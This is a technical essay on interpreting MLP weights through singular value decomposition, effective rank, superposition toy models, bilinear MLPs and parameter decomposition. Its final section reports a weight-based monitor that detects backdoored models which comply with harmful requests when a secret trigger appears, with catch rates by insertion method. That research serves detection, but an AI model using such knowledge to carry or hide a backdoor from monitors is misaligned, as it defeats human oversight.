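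The raw up matrix failed the tests, so the preprint scales its rows by the neurons' average gate activations. If the scaled matrix also fails, one fallback is to decompose W_down diag(ḡ) W_up, where ḡ holds those averages. This product also includes the neurons' output weights. However, averaging discards how a gate's activation varies across tokens. A neuron whose gate is 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest gets the same weight, 0.1, as one whose gate is always 0.1, although the first may respond to something rare and specific.

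The headline result is that all seven matrix types passed in all 26 layers, 182 out of 182. The thresholds make this less impressive than it sounds:

- Directions from tiles have to beat random ones by only 0.005 in energy lift, or 0.002 for matrices adjusted like the up matrix.
- The required reconstruction lift is 0.25 for matrices that write to the residual stream, 0.15 for most others and 0.08 for the adjusted ones.
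- The test of causal effects applies only to matrices that write to the stream, and can't fail a layer before layer 6.
- The software tries several tile sizes and several versions of the adjusted matrices, then keeps the best trial that passes.

The causal test adds an output direction to the stream with strength 2, on up to eight short texts, and records how the final token scores change. It then compares these changes with the scores from multiplying the direction by the unembedding, which is how most token labels are made. A layer passes if the rank correlation is at least 0.05 or if the two lists of top 20 tokens overlap by at least 5%, which takes only two shared tokens.

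The correlations are more informative than the pass rate. For the down matrix, they range from about −0.03 to 0.07 in layers 0 to 5, from 0.14 to 0.54 in layers 9 to 17, and from 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and reach 0.91 in layer 25. In the first six layers of this model, then, an output direction's token label predicts almost nothing about how adding that direction changes the output. The high value in the last layer is almost guaranteed, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it, and a random direction would probably score about as well. Running the test on random directions in every layer would show how much of the correlation is specific to singular vectors and how much comes from the layer's distance to the output.

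## Inferring the number of features from effective rank

An effective rank of 600 for a layer's input matrix doesn't necessarily mean that the layer reads about 600 features, but researchers do make this kind of inference. Wang and colleagues, for example, take Muon's flatter spectra as a sign that it promotes "richer and more diverse features".

A layer's effective rank equals the number of features it reads if the features' directions are all orthogonal and the layer reads them equally strongly. A layer that reads 600 features this way has 600 equal singular values and an effective rank of 600. But superposition lets a layer read far more features than its effective rank, and a layer can also have a high effective rank while reading few features or none.

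### Three features in two dimensions

Take the earlier example of three features stored 120 degrees apart in a plane, and let one ReLU neuron without a bias read each of them. The neurons' input weights are:

- neuron 1: (1, 0)
- neuron 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- neuron 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

Both columns of W_in have a squared length of 1.5, and their dot product is zero, so W^T W is 1.5 times the identity and both singular values are √1.5, or about 1.22. The effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank are therefore all exactly 2. Yet the layer reads three features, because the ReLUs remove the interference whenever only one feature is present.

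The singular vectors don't help either. Because the two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane are valid singular vectors. At most one of them can match a feature, and only by chance, so an SVD routine will usually return two directions that match none of the three features.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when three features are packed into two dimensions, their vectors cancel if all three are present with equal strength. The layer then receives the same zero vector as when none is present, so no later computation can distinguish the two cases.

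With biases, the plane can hold many more features. Suppose 100 neurons have input directions spaced 3.6 degrees apart, each with a bias of −0.9981. A feature of strength 1 gives its own neuron an input of 1 and the nearest neighbours 0.998 before the bias is added, so only its own neuron fires, at about 0.002. Larger output weights can make up for the small activation. This layer distinguishes 100 features with an effective rank of 2, but it's very fragile. A feature of strength 0.9 would activate nothing, and two features at once could activate dozens of neurons.

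A general result explains why effective rank stays at 2. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the squared dot products between different vectors add up to at least n(n − d)/d, counting each pair in both orders. As Shi and colleagues explain, the total reaches this minimum exactly when all d singular values are equal. The arrangement with the least total interference therefore has a flat spectrum, however many features it holds. Effective rank already reaches its maximum of d with d orthogonal features, so adding more can't raise it.

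### Toy models of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on features they had chosen themselves. The input x lists the strengths of n features. A matrix W compresses x to a shorter vector h = Wx, and the network is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(W^T h + b). Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. The reconstruction step resembles the input side of an MLP, because each row of W^T reads one feature from h.

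When the network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, what it stored depended on how often the features were present. If they were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. If each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The table gives idealised values for these arrangements and the earlier ones, assuming all vectors have length one.

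| Arrangement in the plane | Features | Singular values | Sum of squares | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 1.22, 1.22 | 3 | 2 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 1.41, 1.41 | 4 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 1.58, 1.58 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 evenly spaced | 100 | 7.07, 7.07 | 100 | 2 |

The sum of the squared singular values equals the number of features, but effective rank divides by the total and so discards this count. Elhage and colleagues use the sum to estimate how many features a toy network has learned. This works because the network uses the same matrix to store and read each feature, so it reproduces a feature at its original strength only if the feature's vector has length close to 1. Features that the network drops have vectors of length close to 0. An MLP has no such constraint, since a neuron's weights can be larger in W_in and correspondingly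 smaller in W_out, and a single neuron may serve several features.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) counts the features in a similar toy model using the participation ratio of the feature vectors' lengths instead of the singular values. The result can exceed the width, but calculating it requires knowing the feature vectors, which are hard to find in a language model.

Elhage and colleagues also define the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets. It is the squared length of the feature's vector, divided by the sum of all the features' squared projections onto its direction. In the triangle, this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. In the pentagon it is 2/5, and in a pair of opposite vectors it is 1/2. Shi and colleagues restate a theorem that these fractions can't add up to more than the rank of W. So a rank of 2 limits the total to 2, which allows three features at 2/3 each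 or five at 2/5.

To turn a rank into a number of features, you would therefore need the average fraction of a dimension per feature. In toy networks with 30 dimensions and 400 possible features, this average stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, which means the networks learned about 60 features, but it differed at other levels of sparsity. Training settings matter too. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which have 1,000 possible features, changing the weight decay changes the share of features the network represents, even at a fixed width.

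*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the number of features from the effective rank. It uses effective rank to estimate how many axes a set of known feature vectors occupies, then measures superposition as the number of features per axis.

Elhage and colleagues say it's very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks. But a counterexample doesn't need to be realistic to show that effective rank alone can't determine the number of features.

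### How many features an MLP can compute

These toy models store and recover features, whereas an MLP also computes new ones. A standard test case is the logical AND of two features, which is present when both features are present. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious design needs one neuron for each.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a design that needs fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. A later layer detects whether features a and b are both present by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both. Other active features cause some false alarms, but averaging keeps the error small if few features are present at once. The number of neurons needed for m features grows roughly as m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so the rank of the input matrix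 can be far below the number of pairs it helps to detect. Those factors can be enormous, though. Shi and colleagues calculate that one of them, in a related bound, is about 25 billion for a million features.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove an upper limit on how many ANDs a network can compute. Suppose one network design must be able to output m′ given ANDs in any order, with only the weights determining the order. There are m′! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits. If n neurons come with about n² weights of a few bits each, m′ can't exceed roughly n²/log n. This is far less than the number of features that n neurons can merely represent, which can grow exponentially with n.

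The limit is still much higher than the rank. An MLP layer in GPT2-medium has 8.4 million weights, so at one bit per weight, the same counting argument allows about 480,000 computed features, while the effective rank of W_in can't exceed 1,024. If both matrices had rank 100, about 1 million numbers would describe them, and the limit would fall to about 70,000, or 700 times the rank. A lower rank therefore lowers the limit, but not to one feature per dimension. The argument applies only to a design that must handle every order, and a network for one particular list may need fewer weights. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes.

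Biases also matter, but don't appear in the spectrum of W_in. In the theory of *The Ball and the Box* (2026), the number of features that fit in width d grows exponentially with d/k if k of them are active at once and d is large enough. For a layer that detects ANDs, changing only the bias can reduce the number of features it tolerates from m to m^(1/4), for example from a million to about 32, while the effective rank of W_in stays the same.

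*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) compares small networks trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. A network trained on squared error learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest, while one trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, learned all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that in the second network each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features, though the outputs had only about 81% of the correct strength.

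Neither network's input matrix can have a rank above 50. If the network trained on squared error gives each of its 50 features a separate neuron with weights of the same size, its input matrix has an effective rank of 50. The other network computes 100 features, but its input matrix's effective rank can't exceed 50 either.

### High effective rank without many features

A random matrix of the usual MLP shape has nearly the maximum effective rank, so a high effective rank doesn't show that a layer has learned any features. Counting the features that can be read from a layer has a similar problem. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that every AND of the input features can be read from a suitable random MLP. Being able to read a feature therefore doesn't show that the model learned it or that later layers use it.

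A single feature can also take up several dimensions. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as seven points evenly spaced on a circle, and seven neurons read the seven directions. Both singular values are √3.5, or about 1.87, and the effective rank is 2. One could describe this as seven features, one for each day, or as one feature with seven values. The weights are the same in both descriptions, so no formula applied to them can show whether the number of features is one, two or seven. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts in language models span several dimensions or lie along curves, but it isn't known how common this is.

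Effective rank also doesn't account for how often the model uses a direction. If a layer has 100 equal singular values but its inputs vary along only 10 of the input directions, its effective rank is 100, even though the other 90 directions carry no information. Weighting the decomposition by the activation covariance corrects this but undercounts rare features. Suppose instead that those 90 directions each carry a feature that is present with strength 1 on one token in 10,000, while the 10 common directions each have a variance of 1. Each rare feature then has a variance of about 0.0001, and the weighted effective rank is 16, or 10 with squared singular values, even though the layer reads 100 features.

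Counting features directly requires finding them first. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations and computes an entropy measure from its features instead of from singular values, so the layer's width doesn't limit the count. The count is too low if the autoencoder merges several features into one, and too high if it learns features that the model doesn't use, so the paper recommends the measure mainly for comparing networks. Trained decompositions of the weights can also return more components than the rank.

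### What effective rank does limit

A singular value is the gain with which a layer measures its input along one direction. Effective rank limits how many of these gains can be large. If R is the effective rank and c is a fraction between 0 and 1, then

number of input directions with a gain of at least c × s_1 ≤ R / c

This is because the entropy of the shares can't be lower than −log p_1, where p_1 is the largest singular value's share of the total. R is therefore at least 1/p_1, which is the sum of the singular values divided by s_1. If N singular values are at least c × s_1, their sum is at least N × c × s_1, so R is at least N × c. For example, a layer with an effective rank of 100 has at most 200 input directions with at least half the gain of the strongest one. The same argument for squared singular values gives an upper limit on N of (stable rank) / c², which may be tighter.

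This limit holds for any choice of directions, because a subspace where every direction has a gain of at least g can't have more dimensions than there are singular values of at least g. Effective rank thus limits how many independent linear measurements the layer takes with appreciable gain. It doesn't guarantee a minimum number of them, since the earlier matrix had an effective rank of 67 but only one strong direction.

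The full decomposition also identifies a subspace outside which changes to the residual stream barely affect the layer. If a change is orthogonal to the first k input directions, the vector of neuron inputs moves by at most s_{k+1} times the length of the change. For example, if s_{k+1} = 0.01 and the change has length 10, the vector moves by at most 0.1. Similarly, W_out writes very little outside its leading output directions. In a gated MLP, a direction has little effect on the layer only if it is weak in both the gate matrix and the up matrix.

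However, a layer that is insensitive to most directions can still detect most features. Suppose a stream of width 1,024 stores 4,096 features in random directions, and two layers each have 4,096 ReLU neurons, one per feature. Layer A responds only to a random subspace of 100 dimensions, and layer B to one of 900. Each neuron's input weights are the part of its feature's direction that lies inside the layer's subspace, scaled so that their dot product with the full direction is 1. The effective ranks are about 100 for layer A and 875 for layer B.

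About 31% of a typical feature's length lies inside layer A's subspace, so layer A, like layer B, can detect all 4,096 features. However, features interfere with each other more in layer A. Inside a subspace of k dimensions, another active feature changes a neuron's reading by a random amount of typical size 1/√k, which is 0.1 in layer A and 0.03 in layer B. Suppose each neuron has a bias of −0.5, so it fires when its reading exceeds 0.5. The table shows how often a neuron fires when its feature is absent.

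| Other features active | Interference in A | False alarms in A | Interference in B | False alarms in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | under 1 in a million | 0.03 | practically none |
| 10 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.11 | about 1 in a million |
| 50 | 0.71 | 24% | 0.24 | 2% |

If only one other feature is active, both layers work almost perfectly. With ten others active, layer A makes frequent mistakes and layer B makes hardly any. Layer B's higher rank lets it read features accurately when more are active at once, but doesn't increase the total number it can read. Its effective rank would still be about 875 if its weights were random vectors in the same subspace, unrelated to the features.

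Some evidence from real models suggests that extra dimensions help by reducing interference. The average squared overlap between random directions in d dimensions is 1/d. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* argues that if a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, its loss should fall in proportion to 1/d. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for open language models, close to the predicted 1. This match doesn't prove that interference is the cause, and it concerns the width of the whole model, not the rank of its MLP matrices.

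### Experiments that change or compare effective rank

Andriianov and colleagues changed effective rank during training with their spectral weight decay, which subtracts about the same small amount from every singular value after each training step. This subtraction lowers the effective rank by itself, unlike ordinary weight decay. For example, subtracting 1 from the singular values (8, 4, 2, 1, 1) gives (7, 3, 1, 0, 0) and lowers the effective rank from 3.67 to 2.36.

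As noted earlier, this cut the average effective rank of a model with 257 million parameters by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.10%. The average covers all weight matrices except the token embeddings and the output head, so it includes attention as well as MLPs. If effective rank counted features, the model would have lost more than half of its features with almost no increase in loss. That is possible if the lost features were the least useful ones. But the model may instead have packed the same features into fewer dimensions, or much of the original effective rank may have come from weak directions that never carried a feature. We can't tell which explanation is right, because the experiment didn't include a separate count of the features.

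Models with the same effective rank can also perform differently. When Andriianov and colleagues applied the penalty during a short fine-tuning stage instead of throughout pretraining, a 124-million-parameter model had a substantially higher loss at the same effective rank. Lowering the effective rank also raised the loss much more steeply with the Muon optimiser than with Adam.

Their experiments with wrong labels suggest that a lower rank reduces some kind of capacity. They trained small networks on 3,000 images of handwritten digits after replacing up to 60% of the labels with random ones. At 60%, spectral weight decay improved accuracy on clean test data by up to 17.8 percentage points compared with ordinary weight decay, and the networks memorised fewer of the wrong labels. This fits Adler and Shavit's counting argument, because memorising arbitrary labels also requires weights that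 can store a lot of information, but it doesn't show that the networks represented fewer features.

The largest comparison of effective rank across models concerns the unembedding, not an MLP matrix. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, varying the amount of training text, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the models with 28 million parameters, those with a loss near 5 had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Among the smallest models, those with a loss of about 6.5 ranged from 10% to 80%.

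Many of the models with a high effective rank and poor performance were trained on relatively little text, in large batches. For the same amount of text, a batch size of 512 gives a sixteenth as many updates as a batch size of 32. Their weight matrices may still have been close to their random starting values, which have a high effective rank. If so, a high effective rank can be a sign of too little training.

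Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether a low effective rank makes small models deteriorate late in training. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose towards the end as the effective rank fell sharply. They trained a closely matched model in which neither happened, and another whose effective rank became much lower without any rise in loss. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause the deterioration.

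The unembedding is a good counterexample to counting features by rank. In GPT2-medium it has a row for each of about 50,000 tokens and scores each token separately, but its effective rank can't exceed 1,024. The effective ranks in the 108 models varied widely, although the number of tokens to score stayed the same.

### When similar features lie close together

SVD can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, so it can't recover every feature when a model packs in more features than it has dimensions. Millidge accepted this objection to his work with Black on GPT-2, but replied that nobody knows how close language models come to packing in as many features as they can, so SVD may still find a reasonable share of the relevant directions. He added that if a model places features with similar meanings close together, a singular vector may represent a useful average of them.

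The second reply has some support from toy models. Elhage and colleagues found that features that tend to occur together are usually at right angles, but lie side by side if there isn't enough room. With even less room, two such features a and b merge into one direction, (a + b)/√2, which is what principal component analysis would return. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions, which could explain why some of GPT-2's singular vectors had related themes at their two ends, such as fire and ice. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that a narrow hidden layer or weight decay pushes small autoencoders towards low-rank solutions in which words with related meanings form clusters.

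Suppose two features have unit vectors 20 degrees apart, with one neuron reading each. The singular values are 1.39 and 0.25. The first input direction lies halfway between the features and has a cosine of 0.985 with both, so it represents their shared meaning well. The difference between them lies along the second direction, which has less than a fifth of the first's gain. If the features were cats and dogs, keeping only the strongest directions would preserve a direction for pets but lose the distinction between the two.

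This reply defends the singular vectors, but effective rank still doesn't count features. Suppose a layer reads 500 features in 10 clusters of 50, with one neuron for each feature. The dot product of two features is 0.9 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. The matrix then has 10 singular values of 6.72, one for each cluster, and 490 of 0.32 for the differences within clusters. If the clusters had slightly different strengths, so that SVD didn't mix them, the first ten input directions would summarize the ten themes very well. But the effective rank is 279, which matches neither the number of clusters nor the number of features, because the many weak directions add up. The participation ratio is 12.3, much closer to the number of clusters. Only the algebraic rank gives 500, and in a layer with 4,096 neurons and a stream of width 1,024, training noise would raise it to 1,024.

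## Choosing between singular vectors and other ways to take the weights apart

SVD returns at most d orthogonal directions per matrix and ignores the activation function between W_in and W_out. Other methods avoid one or both of these limits, but most need text, training or a different kind of model. Hardly anyone has compared them directly with SVD.

### Reading single neurons

The alternative that takes the least compute is to interpret each neuron from its row of W_in and column of W_out. This needs no data or training, and it pairs every input vector with an output vector because it keeps the coordinates in which f acts.

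In the earlier example, a layer has two ReLU neurons with input weights (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and both write (0, 1). Comparing the neuron patterns of the singular vectors showed no link between input and output. Looking at the neurons individually shows that the first writes (0, 1) when the first input coordinate is positive, and the second does so when it is negative.

A gated neuron has a gate row, an up row and a down column to interpret. When its gate is open, the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of its down column, depending on the sign of the input's dot product with the up row. One gated neuron may therefore need two labels for its output, one for each sign.

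The main drawback of using neurons is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. There are also more neurons to label than input directions. Millidge and Black labelled about 160 directions an hour by hand. At that rate, the 4,096 neurons in one layer of GPT2-medium would take about 26 hours, compared with about 6 for the layer's 1,024 input directions.

The comparisons between neurons and singular vectors favour SVD, but they are weak. Millidge and Black preferred the token lists of singular vectors to those of neurons, but they didn't use blind labelling or matched controls. In the tiled-SVD experiments on Gemma-2-2B, the top singular directions captured more of the layer's output than the largest output columns did in four of five layers. This doesn't show that the directions are easier to interpret, because a direction can capture much of the output without having a clear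 meaning.

Explaining single weights instead of neurons works poorly in ordinary models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses a language model to write a short description of when a given weight matters, then checks the description on held-out text. The method succeeded for 5–9% of the nonzero weights in two ordinary models, and for 17–35% in two weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero.

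### Bilinear MLPs: an exact link from input to output

If a gated MLP has no activation function f, its weights determine exactly how each output depends on the input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) use this in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* to connect the layer's input and output sides without approximation.

Neuron a computes (w_a · x)(v_a · x) from its two input rows and adds that multiple of its output column o_a to the stream. To study one output direction u, take the dot product of u with everything the layer writes:

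u · MLP(x) = Σ (u · o_a)(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = x^T Q x

Q = Σ (u · o_a)(w_a v_a^T + v_a w_a^T) / 2

Both sums run over the neurons. Averaging w_a v_a^T with its transpose makes Q symmetric and doesn't change x^T Q x. A symmetric matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors e_i with real eigenvalues λ_i, so

u · MLP(x) = λ_1 (e_1 · x)² + λ_2 (e_2 · x)² + …

Each term depends on only one input direction. Stacking the Q matrices for all d output coordinates gives a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with one index for the output and two for the pair of inputs.

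A single neuron with input rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) multiplies the two coordinates of x. If u is its output column and has length one, Q has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, with eigenvectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). At x = (1, 1), the two eigenvectors contribute 1 and 0, so the output is 1. At x = (1, 0), they contribute 1/4 and −1/4, which cancel. The neuron acts as an AND gate for these inputs, as the pair of opposite eigenvalues shows. Separate SVDs of the two input matrices would return (1, 0) and (0, 1) without showing that the layer multiplies the two coordinates.

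Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on short children's stories. They took their output directions from a sparse autoencoder and looked at one that promotes positive words after a negation such as "not". Its Q had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Features for negative words and features for negation interacted strongly with each other and barely with themselves, so the output depended on both being present. An approximation using only the two leading eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation. The researchers chose this example for its clarity.

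In a broader test on three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters, a single eigenvector per feature gave an average correlation of about 0.65 on the tokens where the feature was active. However, the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation using two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, but lowered the autoencoder's reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. A low-rank Q therefore reflects the choice of output direction as well as the layer.

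Image classifiers gave cleaner results because each class supplies an output direction. For handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors for "5" detected its top stroke and its bottom curve. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, and the first eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs. But without noise in the training images, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels at the edges.

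They also tried a public puzzle in which a classifier labels images by a hidden rule. On a bilinear version of the classifier, they could read the rule from a single eigenvector. The rule was similarity to one particular image or its negative. Earlier solvers needed the dataset and a hint, but they worked on the original network, where this method doesn't apply.

If no output directions are available, one can flatten the tensor into a matrix with d rows and d² columns and take its ordinary SVD. Each output direction this produces has its own Q. Scaling a neuron's input row up and its output column down to match doesn't change the tensor, so the tensor's effective rank, unlike those of the separate matrices, doesn't depend on how training split the neuron's scale between its input and output weights. Pearce and colleagues tried the flattened SVD only on digits, where its results were no easier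 to interpret than those of the analysis by class.

This method requires the model to be bilinear. In a small language model, the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU after training on the same amount of text and 1.336 after the same training time. An existing model can also be converted by gradually making its activation function linear during fine-tuning. For TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, this took 400 million tokens and gave a loss of 2.217, compared with 2.168 for the same fine-tuning without the conversion. The eigenvectors then describe the converted model, which may compute some things differently from the original.

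The eigenvectors for a single output direction are still orthogonal, and Pearce and colleagues expect this to make them harder to interpret when Q has high rank.

### Parameter decomposition: more components than the rank

SVD writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, and so does parameter decomposition, but without requiring the terms to be orthogonal or limiting their number to the rank:

W = u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T + … + u_C v_C^T + Δ

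C can be larger than d, and Δ is the part of the matrix that the components leave out. A matrix has infinitely many such decompositions. The training optimizes for one in which the model needs only a few components on any one input.

The earlier layer with three features at 120 degrees shows how this requirement can select the right components. The weights are split into one component per neuron, each holding that neuron's input weights. When only feature 2 is present, neuron 2 has a pre-activation of 1 and the others have −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. Removing the components for neurons 1 and 3 changes their pre-activations to 0, which leaves the layer's output the same, so feature 2 needs only one component, as do the other two features.

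If we use the two SVD terms along the axes instead, both contribute to neuron 2's reading of 1 for feature 2, the vector (−0.5, 0.87). The reading drops to 0.75 without the first term and to 0.25 without the second. Features 2 and 3 each need both terms and feature 1 needs one, an average of 1.67 terms per feature. Minimizing the number of terms needed per feature therefore favors the three components, even though the matrix has rank 2.

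Two methods from 2025 introduced this approach. In Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, each component has weights throughout the network, so it takes as much memory to store as the model itself. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition instead uses rank-one pieces of single matrices. It trains a second network to predict which pieces are necessary at each token, then tests the prediction by removing random combinations of the pieces predicted to be unnecessary. The experiments in both papers mainly used toy models.

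*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, extended the approach to a complete language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose full or partial removal does the most damage. Without this test, training could produce a separate component for every text, each reproducing the right output on that text and switched off on all others. Such components would interfere with one another whenever several were partly on.

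The model has 67 million parameters, four layers, a residual stream of width 768 and ordinary GELU MLPs with 3,072 neurons each. The decomposition allowed up to 38,912 components, of which 9,972 stayed live, meaning the model needed them at least occasionally. Each layer has six matrices of rank at most 768, so their ranks add up to at most 4,608.

| Layer | Live components | Share of the maximum combined rank | Needed per token |
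|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 80% | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18% | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 42% | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 75% | 92.0 |

Every layer has fewer live components than its maximum combined rank. In layer 1, the four attention matrices have 386 live components. If both counts use the same definition of "live", the two MLP matrices have the remaining 462, an average of 231 each, which is less than a third of the maximum rank. In the other layers, a single MLP matrix could still have more than 768 live components, because the layer totals include attention.

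The number of components in use stayed about the same when training started with half, twice or four times as many available, so the low counts weren't due to a shortage of components. But 462 rank-one terms can't add up to two matrices of rank 768. If the matrices have full rank, most of that rank must lie in Δ and in components that the method classified as unnecessary.

How far to trust that judgement depends on the test:

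| Components switched on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All components, without Δ | 2.72 |
| Necessary ones fully, others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Every component with an importance above zero | 2.94 |

The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the rise from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks. The decomposition holds up only briefly against a deliberate search for harmful combinations. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be the wrong target, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from many unused components. They also say that their decomposition is less robust than they would like.

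Their experiments give reason to doubt small sets of directions found by learned masks. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With six components on and all the others off, the probability rises to 0.895, but it drops below 0.0005 when the others are set adversarially. A set of 150 components, chosen with adversarial testing, keeps it at 0.443. Ahmad and colleagues did not adversarially test their masks over singular directions, so the 3.2% of directions they kept for a similar pronoun task may understate how many the model uses.

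### Tying components to activations

VPD judges its components by their effect on the model's final output, a signal that has to travel back through every later layer. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, published in September, train each component at the matrix it belongs to. In their method, ASPD, an encoder turns the residual stream at each token into a sparse list of features. Feature c also switches component c on or off. Training requires the features to reconstruct the stream and the active components to reconstruct the matrix's output:

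W x ≈ sum of (v_c · x) u_c over the active components

They decomposed one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and one in Gemma-2-2B, using 2 billion tokens of text for each. The GPT-2 small matrix had 24,576 components, 32 times its maximum rank of 768, and the Gemma-2-2B matrix had 36,864, 16 times its maximum rank of 2,304. These numbers were chosen in advance, so they don't show how many components each matrix needs. On average, 32 components were active per token.

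In the interpretability test, a language model saw five passages, four on which one component was active and one on which a different component was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 small, W_in in layer 0 | Gemma-2-2B, W_out in layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 62% |
| Transcoder fitted to the one matrix | 54% | 29% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% |

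The test uses only when a component is active, which in ASPD depends on the encoder. The encoder is essentially a sparse autoencoder, so ASPD could get a high score even if the weights attached to each feature were meaningless. VPD's score in GPT-2 also rises to 53% after dropping tokens where the component has little importance, although in Gemma it stays near chance.

The editing test is more informative about the weights. Cao and colleagues picked a feature in the matrix's output, subtracted the components that most affected it, and measured what share of the total change in features fell on the chosen one. In GPT-2 the share was 4.0% for ASPD and 1.7% for VPD. ASPD did about three times as well as removing the same number of random components, while VPD did slightly worse than random. Even with ASPD, 96% of the change fell on other features. ASPD also doesn't require its components to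 add up to W, so subtracting one may remove something that W never contained.

None of these main comparisons includes singular vectors. Cao and colleagues say earlier SVD methods have limited interpretability but don't score them, and Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD with transcoders. The odd-one-out test would be easy to run on singular vectors, using the passages where each vector's reading is unusually high. Until someone runs it, we won't know how much the extra training helps.

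### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces the whole MLP with a wider one, trained to produce the same output from the same input with only a few active neurons. Each neuron's input and output vectors link an input direction to an output direction across the activation function, which SVD can't do. However, the transcoder may compute its outputs differently from the original MLP. Larger transcoders also tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so their size partly determines how many features they find. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and found that VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they trained both on the same objective.

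### What fine-tuning added

SVD remains attractive for comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. Subtracting the old weights from the new leaves

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

and the SVD of ΔW ranks the changes. Suppose the base matrix has a thousand singular values between 1 and 10, and fine-tuning adds one new step with strength 0.5. In the fine-tuned matrix this step is hard to find. In ΔW it is the only one, because everything the two models share cancels, including any leftover noise from the random starting weights. The common method LoRA, which trains a low-rank update and leaves the original weights alone, makes this especially convenient. If the update has rank 8, ΔW has at most eight nonzero singular values.

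Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to monitor models for behaviour that someone trained into them. They decompose ΔW for the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix in every layer, and keep the top 20 output directions of each. While the model runs on ordinary text, they record the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and the activations. They flag any input that produces a cosine outside one of these ranges, and widen that range.

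False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more text. If n inputs come in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm on that input is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

The main test used backdoored models, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. The table shows how many triggered conversations the monitor caught by the end of the model's reply. False alarms stayed below 1% throughout.

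| How the backdoor got in | Types of trigger | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% for four types, 67% for one |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 3 | 93% to 100% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 1 | 99.8% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 67%. They attribute that case to its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary text. They report a much better result with other words. On the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, the monitor caught 98.7% to 100%. A comparison method based on the size of the activation change caught 11.5% to 97.4%, at a false alarm rate of 2%.

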